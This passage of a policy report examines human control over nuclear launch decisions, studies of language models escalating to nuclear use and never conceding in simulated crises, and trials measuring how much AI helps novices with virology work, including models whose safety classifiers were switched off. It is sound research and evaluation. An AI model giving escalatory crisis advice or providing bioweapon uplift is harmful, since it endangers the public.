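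Suppose two states say they keep a human in the loop. In the first, officers compare warnings from separate sensors, staff write several options, the president questions advisers and picks one, and crews turn their keys. In the second, software merges the sensor readings, classifies them as an attack and puts one recommended strike on the leader's screen. The leader presses a button, and software sends the order and fires the missiles. Both states can truthfully repeat the Lima sentence, but several people in the first have a chance to notice a mistake, while in the second only the leader does and has nothing to check the screen against.

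A third state might let the strike proceed after three minutes unless the leader cancels it. Its government could call this human control because the leader can veto the strike. But if the leader slept through those three minutes, it would be harder to say that the leader had decided anything.

### Three hard cases

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, launch authority passed to a small crew in a bunker, who could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

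With the crew in place, Perimeter satisfies the Lima sentence, because people make the final choice. Without the crew, the only human act would be switching the system on. The more natural reading is that this would break the pledge, because the leaders would have chosen a rule and left a machine to determine, perhaps wrongly, whether the facts met it. But a government could argue that switching it on was the decision to use nuclear weapons, made in advance and on a condition, and the text doesn't settle the question. The question already matters, because North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers their command system. That provision may only mean that officers would carry out a plan without waiting for orders.

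Perimeter did not need AI in the modern sense. A pledge about human control therefore has to cover simple automation too, or a state could comply while automating the decision with older technology.

In the second case, a leader sees only options written by a machine. The leader may choose freely among them but does not control what was left out, such as waiting for a second sensor or telephoning the rival. One reasonable test is whether the leader can ask for an option that is not on the list, and whether anyone in the room can explain how the software produced the listed options. The Lima statement requires neither. Under the 2022 wording, a person would have to be involved in preparing the options, if preparing them counts as critical. Experiments can test how readily people defer to such advice.

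Short decision times make both problems worse. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a state fires its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Suppose the leader has four minutes, and reaching the leader, giving the briefing and authenticating the order take one minute each. That leaves one minute to think, which is too short to investigate the warning, so the decision depends mostly on the person or system that produced it.

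In a real conflict, leaders can have even less time than this. During the conflict of May 2025, India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues note that this gives Pakistan a strong reason to automate its assessment. AI might also give commanders more time to think by detecting an attack sooner, provided they do not simply plan for a faster response.

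The three-country paper of 2022 comes closest to addressing decision time. It mentions policies that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do, but doesn't specify how much is enough. Giving up launch on warning would probably protect human control better than any sentence about AI, but states seem to be holding on to it more firmly.

### What the nine nuclear-armed states have said

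All five nuclear-armed members of the NPT seem to accept human control as an unwritten norm, but they have never declared it together. The public positions vary a good deal:

| State | Position on AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| United States | Policy since 2022: a human in the loop for actions critical to starting or ending nuclear use; Lima in 2024 |
| China | Lima in 2024; since then, human control over "relevant weapon systems" |
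| France, Britain | Human control and involvement, in the 2022 paper and again in 2024 |
| Russia | No clear official position; the missile force's commander opposes replacing humans for now |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the same language as France and Britain in 2024 |
| India | No official position; retired officers call for human oversight |
| Israel, North Korea | No clear official position |

The American policy is less secure than it looks, because the Trump administration published no nuclear review in 2025 and so has neither replaced nor formally renewed the 2022 text. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, did repeat the commitment to the Senate in March 2025.

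China's position has become vaguer since the Lima statement. In 2021 China told the UN that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without naming them. The Lima statement specified nuclear weapons, but China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to the older phrase instead of repeating the Lima wording. Saalman treats the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift. The change may also be ordinary drafting, since the white paper covered military AI in general and a promise about all relevant weapons should include nuclear ones.

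Russia's most informative statement came from Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands its missile forces. He said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not yet fully studied even the AI they were introducing for some routine operations. His objection is to the current state of the technology, so it could disappear as the technology improves.

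Governments say much less about the systems they use. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, which mentioned opportunities for adopting AI "into the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton's successor went further in March 2026, calling AI "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, quoted the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark shows that AI now handles information close to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not establish that AI is part of the warning or launch systems, because Strategic Command also does much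 planning and analysis around them.

Saalman collected reports of AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, missile guidance and satellite imagery. Much of this is inferred from technical papers, procurement contracts and press reports, and some of it concerns what AI could add to a weapon rather than what it already does. China is also building a layered network of early-warning radars and satellites, though nobody has publicly linked AI to China's move toward faster launch. In India, the reported uses are mostly in missile production and drones, and Indian envoys to the UN have refused to discuss nuclear uses of AI with Saalman.

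Some of the most destabilising uses of AI fall outside nuclear command. Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that American AI might become able to track mobile missile launchers, and that weakening a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate could be enough to push it to strike first. An American weapons laboratory raised a similar concern in 2024 about the submarines that carry US missiles. A country worried about losing its missiles has a reason to launch faster and automate more, and the Lima sentence does not reduce that worry.

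### American law and the multilateral texts

Congress has considered turning the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so the draft has about the same scope as the Lima sentence.

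The same draft is much more specific about autonomous weapons in general. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. A definition of human control over nuclear warning or planning could include most of these requirements.

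Other governments have been reluctant to go even as far as the 2022 paper. The United States put the paper's language into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before inviting other countries to sign that November. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) report in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that American consultations with allies had shown that more discussion was needed. Officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried privately that insisting on human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

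The wording appeared again in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of conferences for governments. More than 60 countries endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it, and India has not endorsed it either. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to the narrower sentence. China may object more to forums it sees as Western-led than to the principle.

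The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole, not only over the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI will not start such decisions by itself and, where security allows, to explain how they carry out those policies. It mentions the Lima statement and encourages similar statements.

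The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS. That includes Britain and France, whose policies the resolution cites with apparent approval.

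The United States voted no. It objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general as a step toward "centralized control over a critical technology", but that explanation does not address the nuclear text. The difference in scope may have mattered more, since a demand for human control over all of nuclear command would affect warning and communication systems that these states already automate to some degree.

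The NPT would be a more natural place for nuclear-armed and other states to negotiate, because five of the nine nuclear powers belong to it. In papers for its 2026 review conference, groups of non-nuclear states warned of errors, faster escalation, biased data, misuse of AI, and attacks on the satellites that nuclear command depends on. All of these concern the process before a launch decision. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the treaty, so even a strong NPT text would not cover the region where decision times are shortest.

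No nuclear-armed state belongs to the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On 4 December 2026, its 75 parties called for human control of all nuclear weapons and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the meeting, according to the Associated Press report in 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Talks on autonomous weapons, where much of the vocabulary of human control began, are also moving slowly. They ended in November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, but Russia's opposition had weakened that commitment, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

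### A promise about something nobody planned

Critics can fairly object that Lima forbids only what neither side wanted to do. Shanahan himself says automated launch authority is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit, while the subtler effects of AI on intelligence and advice are not. Some experts call such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states add benchmarks and rules. Leaders may also think they have dealt with AI and nuclear weapons after addressing only the easiest part.

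Defenders reply that the sentence gives officials a reason to meet and something to define. Shanahan calls it "an important beginning" and hopes official and unofficial talks will take it further. There is little sign of this so far. In the two years since Lima, the United States and China have not even published a list of the functions that human control covers. The change of American president two months after Lima explains only part of the delay.

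A better defence of the promise does not depend on talks. Karakaev's use of "currently" suggests that a state with no wish to automate a launch today might reconsider once the software is reliable and warning times are shorter. A promise made now, while it is easy to keep, could then become inconvenient to break, especially if American law and other countries' declarations repeat it. The benefit would be modest, but larger if the promise covered a machine's report of an attack as well as the final decision to launch.

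### What states could exchange

The United States and China guard their nuclear command systems too closely to let a rival inspect them, and an inspection might reveal little about human control anyway. An inspector could see a person at every console during an exercise without learning whether those people were making decisions or approving whatever appeared on their screens. The software might also behave differently in a real alert, or engineers might change it the next day. A full inspection would also have to cover more than 100 nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone, plus the ordinary networks connected to them.

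According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term for nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American term includes warning, planning and decision-making. A first exchange could therefore be about doctrine. Each side could go through the steps from warning to launch and say where it requires a person, what that person must be able to do, and what happens if the person does not respond. Some disclosure is possible, since India published an outline of its command structure in 2003 without revealing anything an attacker could use. Neither side would have proof that the other's answers were true, but each would know what the other had promised.

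Governments could also agree on testing standards. They could compare how they test AI for false alarms, how they check that training data is sound, and which failures would make them withdraw a system, without showing each other the system itself. In 2022 the United States ordered a review of how well its nuclear forces guard against accidents and unauthorised use. Su and colleagues suggest that such reviews should examine AI failures, and that states could develop shared methods for assessing them. Sharing a general description of these methods would be fairly safe, but sharing detailed results would not, because a list of the inputs that confuse a warning system would show an adversary how to deceive it.

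Saalman proposes starting with AI's functions instead of doctrine. Technical journals and industry reports contain some information about what AI does in each country's weapons. China is less open than the United States, but the gap is smaller in these publications than in official policy statements. Experts could list the uses of AI described in public sources and ask each other which they find most threatening. American officials might learn, for example, that China worries more about AI for tracking mobile launchers than about AI in an American command post.

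Some limits would be easier to monitor. Su and colleagues suggest banning nuclear weapons that navigate and attack autonomously, before anyone deploys one. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing, would be the obvious test case. The ban would probably have to cover any autonomous craft that could carry a nuclear warhead, because a state could otherwise describe its drone as conventional. Outsiders can sometimes see such craft in tests or at their bases, but they cannot see how autonomous the software is.

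States could also agree on conduct around each other's nuclear forces. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union adopted rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, and similar rules could keep AI-guided underwater drones away from missile submarines. Unlike a breach of the Lima promise, a breach of these rules could sometimes be observed directly by the other navy. But states would have to give up some tracking of enemy submarines, which their navies want to do, whereas they do not want to automate launch.

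## How AI advice affects decisions in a nuclear crisis

A leader could keep the Lima pledge and still depend on AI for all the warnings and advice behind a decision to launch. On a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating asked what having a human in the loop means "if the human is getting all their information from AI". If the advice is wrong and the leader believes it, human control over the decision offers little protection.

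The severity of the problem depends on what AI models advise in a crisis and how readily people follow that advice. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately, and with participants who will never have to order a launch.

### Models playing both sides

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a single language model ran all eight invented countries in each simulation, choosing among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes, over 14 turns. The experiment covered five models in three scenarios, with ten simulations of each combination. All five models escalated, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and some simulations grew much more violent in a single turn for no obvious reason. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions or less for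 every model except GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without training to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its rate was about 7%, and its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but the gap between GPT-4-Base and the others suggests that training matters a good deal.

The best-known experiment is reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete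 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76%, a side threatened strategic strikes on the rival's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

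King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure that made headlines to threats. Payne's paper reports that the two sides signalled nuclear intentions in 95% of games and that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

Nuclear use also sounds worse as a rate per game than as a rate per choice. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would contain at least one. Choices within a game are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model could avoid nuclear weapons on most turns and still use them in nearly every game.

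The rules also pushed the models to escalate. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to another rule, which was meant to simulate the fog of war. When a model chose any nuclear-level action, even a threat, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. This happened 46 times in the 21 games and produced two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. It is reasonable to include accidents in a simulated crisis, but the models' own choices are a better guide to what they would advise.

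In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of these games explains much of the escalation. They let AI players describe their moves freely and set their own goals in a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was instead given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also changed both the goals and the menu of options from Payne's design, so they can't tell which change mattered.

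Their result is only partly reassuring, because an AI adviser in a real headquarters would also follow instructions someone wrote, perhaps in a hurry. An officer who asks how to win before Friday may get very different advice from one who asks how to end the crisis.

### Asking the same question again

The largest test avoids some of these problems by using scenarios instead of a game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

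The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president's staff could therefore get a recommendation to threaten nuclear attack, then get a milder one when they asked the same model again. Consistency would not make the advice good, as Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often.

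The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine. In a smaller follow-up test where the models explained their reasoning, a quarter of the answers on China's behalf mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether experts would have made fewer threats or agreed with each other more often.

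### Models beside human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of human experts and language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. In the scenario, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The game was played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and three GPT models then simulated teams playing it. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the humans to use the AI weapon for targeting, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon.

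The models' simulated players barely differed, even when the instructions described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. That is a serious weakness in an adviser, because a leader in a crisis wants to know what one particular rival will do. A more recent game showed a similar weakness. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia, defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-played Russia over five turns, covering about a day of an Arctic crisis. The AI put realistic pressure on them through economic coercion and deniable operations, but the institute found it poor at modelling leaders' psychology and the volatile decisions typical of Russia in a crisis.

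People have sometimes been more aggressive than AI. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan game in December 2023 in which the human team playing the American National Security Council tried to coerce China, while an AI's recommendations were more defensive. One game with one team proves little, but it is some evidence against the idea that AI always urges escalation.

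None of these games measured how AI advice changes people's decisions, because the AI was an opponent in the Arctic game and a separate set of players in the others. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for experiments on how AI influences real people making hard decisions. For now, the best evidence comes from a much simpler task.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was sometimes wrong,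 and participants could change their minds. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and less common among those who knew a lot.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

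Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This mistake can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

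The cadets' result is encouraging about training, but the study can't establish that training caused the difference, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI. The result is weaker evidence about presidents, who would hear the advice from a room full of officials, some of whom may have used the same software. The cadets also faced no consequences for misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft.

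Kahn and colleagues cite a review showing that people over-trust automation more when it is almost always right. This should worry anyone who runs a warning system, because officers may see a good system work properly for years before it makes a serious mistake, by which time they have good reason to trust it.

### Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, sirens sounded and Stanislav Petrov's screen showed five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. He recognised that the alarm was false. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians told him that they couldn't find the missiles on radar or through telescopes. It also made no sense to him that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

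Some simple arithmetic shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. In 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

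99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. A leader who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily assume that the chance of an attack is 99%.

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack. It is more useful to see what happens when one of them changes:

| Change from the first example | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects 99.99% of attacks | 1% |
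| False alarms fall to 0.01% of days | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.001% of days | 50% |
| The prior chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A second, independent system also gives an alarm | 91% |
| A second, independent system detects nothing | 0.01% |

Almost all alarms come on days when there is no attack, so detecting more attacks hardly makes an alarm more reliable. Reducing false alarms would help a great deal, and AI might well do that.

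The prior chance of an attack matters just as much, and it is partly a political judgement. Petrov relied on such a judgement when he asked why anyone would send only five missiles. If an AI analysis of the rival's intentions persuades a leader that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the same sensor alarm goes from probably false to even odds. Yet the models in the war games looked weak at predicting what a particular leader would do.

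Petrov also knew that the radar showed nothing. This evidence was weaker than the last row of the table suggests, because ground radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, some minutes after launch, but it came from a separate source. If one AI program interprets both satellite and radar data, a single fault could produce two alarms. In the extreme case, where the second alarm always copies the first, officers would think an attack was 91% likely when the real figure was still 1%. If the program merged the readings into one warning, officers might not know that the radar had detected nothing.

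### Whether people are the greater danger

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that experiments like Payne's address the wrong problem, because political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine against it, let alone hand over the decision. It adds that armed forces have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects are unlikely to appear in published tenders.

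On this view, AI is dangerous because it makes human mistakes more likely. It drives an arms race that leaves both sides feeling less safe, and it produces fake images that have already misled heads of state. It also helps guide hypersonic weapons that could cut a leader's time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, worried in 2018 that leaders who believed AI would make hesitation dangerous might develop "itchier trigger fingers", even with humans nominally in control.

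This argument is convincing about delegation but less so about advice. Even a leader who would never follow a machine against their own judgement may have formed that judgement from the machine's report. In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. AI Frontiers' own concern about fake images is also about what leaders see before they decide.

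A more optimistic argument is that good advice could make leaders' decisions safer. Besides giving them more time, AI could prevent some false alarms. Petrov would not have had to decide whether a missile warning was real if the software had recognised sunlight on clouds. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI's main effect is to help people think differently about escalation and risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that warnings in this field generally rest on strong assumptions that uncertainty is harmful. That seems fair, since a leader who isn't sure what a rival's AI can do, or whether their own is right, might become more cautious.

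Past crises don't show whether people or machines would make better decisions. Brookings' *How Unchecked AI Could Trigger a Nuclear War* describes another crisis in 1983, in which Soviet forces readied nuclear weapons because of a NATO exercise with dummy warheads. Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised against responding in kind. Brookings suggests that an AI might have started a war in this and two other Cold War crises, but this is speculation, since no such AI existed. People also proposed some very dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, and had time to reconsider them. The crises we can study all ended without nuclear war, so they probably make human judgement look more reliable than it is.

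### What an agreement should cover

The evidence supports widening the Lima pledge to include warning and intelligence. It doesn't support banning AI from either, because fewer false alarms would make both countries safer. The most useful rule would probably require people to compare readings from at least two kinds of sensor before a leader considers a launch, with no single AI program having interpreted or merged those readings. This would preserve the independent check that Petrov had.

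The briefing also needs rules. Shanahan's proposal to disclose AI-generated assessments is a start, but leaders also need to know how much to trust them. Officials should have to report the system's false-alarm rate and whether its answer changed when they repeated or reworded the question. Any list of options that AI has helped to write should include waiting for more information and contacting the rival. Payne's models never made a concession, so people should not rely on software to suggest one. Officers should practise with systems that are sometimes wrong, and learn to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice.

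Most of these rules would be as hard to check from outside as the Lima pledge. Governments would still have some reason to follow them, because a country that launches missiles in response to a false alarm invites retaliation.

The United States and China could begin with an experiment that has not yet been done. Retired officials from both countries would work through the same invented crisis, some with advice from publicly available models and some without, and researchers would plant errors in the advice. Neither government would have to reveal how its warning system works. Bringing the participants together looks feasible, since SIPRI has already held a scenario workshop on AI and nuclear escalation with diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

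## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Researchers have tested how much AI helps people with biology tasks by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Nobody has run a similar experiment on officials using AI advice in a nuclear crisis. In the largest biology trial in a physical laboratory, hardly anyone finished the work, and the people who had AI did no better than those without it. In another trial, conducted entirely on computers, AI helped a great deal. Both trials tested people with little training, and the models have improved since, so neither result is a current estimate of the danger.

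### Chatbots and design tools

AI could contribute to a biological weapon in two ways. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT can explain published biology, suggest a procedure and help work out why an experiment failed. The fear is that it could lead a novice through work that specialists already know how to do. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, that predicts or proposes biological parts. An expert might use one to make something new, but a novice would usually not know what to ask for or what to do with the result.

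The dangers from chatbots and from biological design tools require different agreements. A handful of companies run the most capable chatbots and can monitor how people use them, so governments could start by agreeing on rules for those companies. University groups make many of the design tools and often publish them for anyone to download, so an agreement on those tools would have to cover scientific publishing and data.

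The distinction is becoming less clear because general-purpose models now do design work too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model leads on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including protein design.

### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from AI, beyond what other available tools give them. Researchers cannot watch one person learn the same skill twice, so they randomly assign people to two groups, one with AI and the internet and the other with only the internet. They calculate uplift by dividing the first group's success rate by the second's, and a result of 1 means AI made no difference.

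The ratio is easy to misread when success is rare. Suppose a project has a planning stage, which a novice gets right 20% of the time, and a laboratory stage, which succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of completing both is 1%. If AI raises success in planning to 80% but doesn't help with the laboratory work, that chance rises to 4%. The laboratory stage still keeps the overall chance low, but the uplift is fourfold, which is one reason people can disagree sharply about the same results.

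### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

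Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had an equipped laboratory but no instructor or written procedure, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and it succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

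The main result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative, as it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

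Specialists and forecasters with strong track records had also expected more, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they thought that many things besides laboratory skill limit such outbreaks. A doubling would still be serious, and the trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies only to models that people no longer use much.

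### High scores that did not carry over

The trial surprised people partly because the same generation of models had done so well on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties in early 2025. Scores have risen since:

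| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Human experts, on average | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Companies also use different parts of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only the 107 questions without images.

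Experts who do this work answer fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, so a low score doesn't show that someone is unable to do it, and a high score may not show that they can. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) adds that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in the hard questions that researchers think matter most for real risks, so the trend is still worrying even if the tests overstate the danger.

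Written tasks are also where novices gain most from AI. In a trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices often made the results worse. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical blog post, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. Those rounded figures give a ratio nearer 3.4, so the published one presumably comes from a statistical model. The post is right that 17% is a poor score, but the improvement from a low starting point is still real.

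The gap between test and laboratory results may exist because experts write the test questions. A novice may not know which question to ask, or notice that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

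The models' mistakes seem to explain more of the gap than people first thought. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right combination and method in their last attempt. Because only 12 of the 56 finished, the problem had looked like a lack of hand skill. Counting only the 29 who could have succeeded, up to 41% did.

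The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since people who got the earlier choice right were probably more able in general. The reanalysis still undermines the claim that the novices' only problem was a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that these models answer badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though this is only a prediction. Little research has examined whether test scores translate into laboratory performance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review cited by Hong and colleagues.

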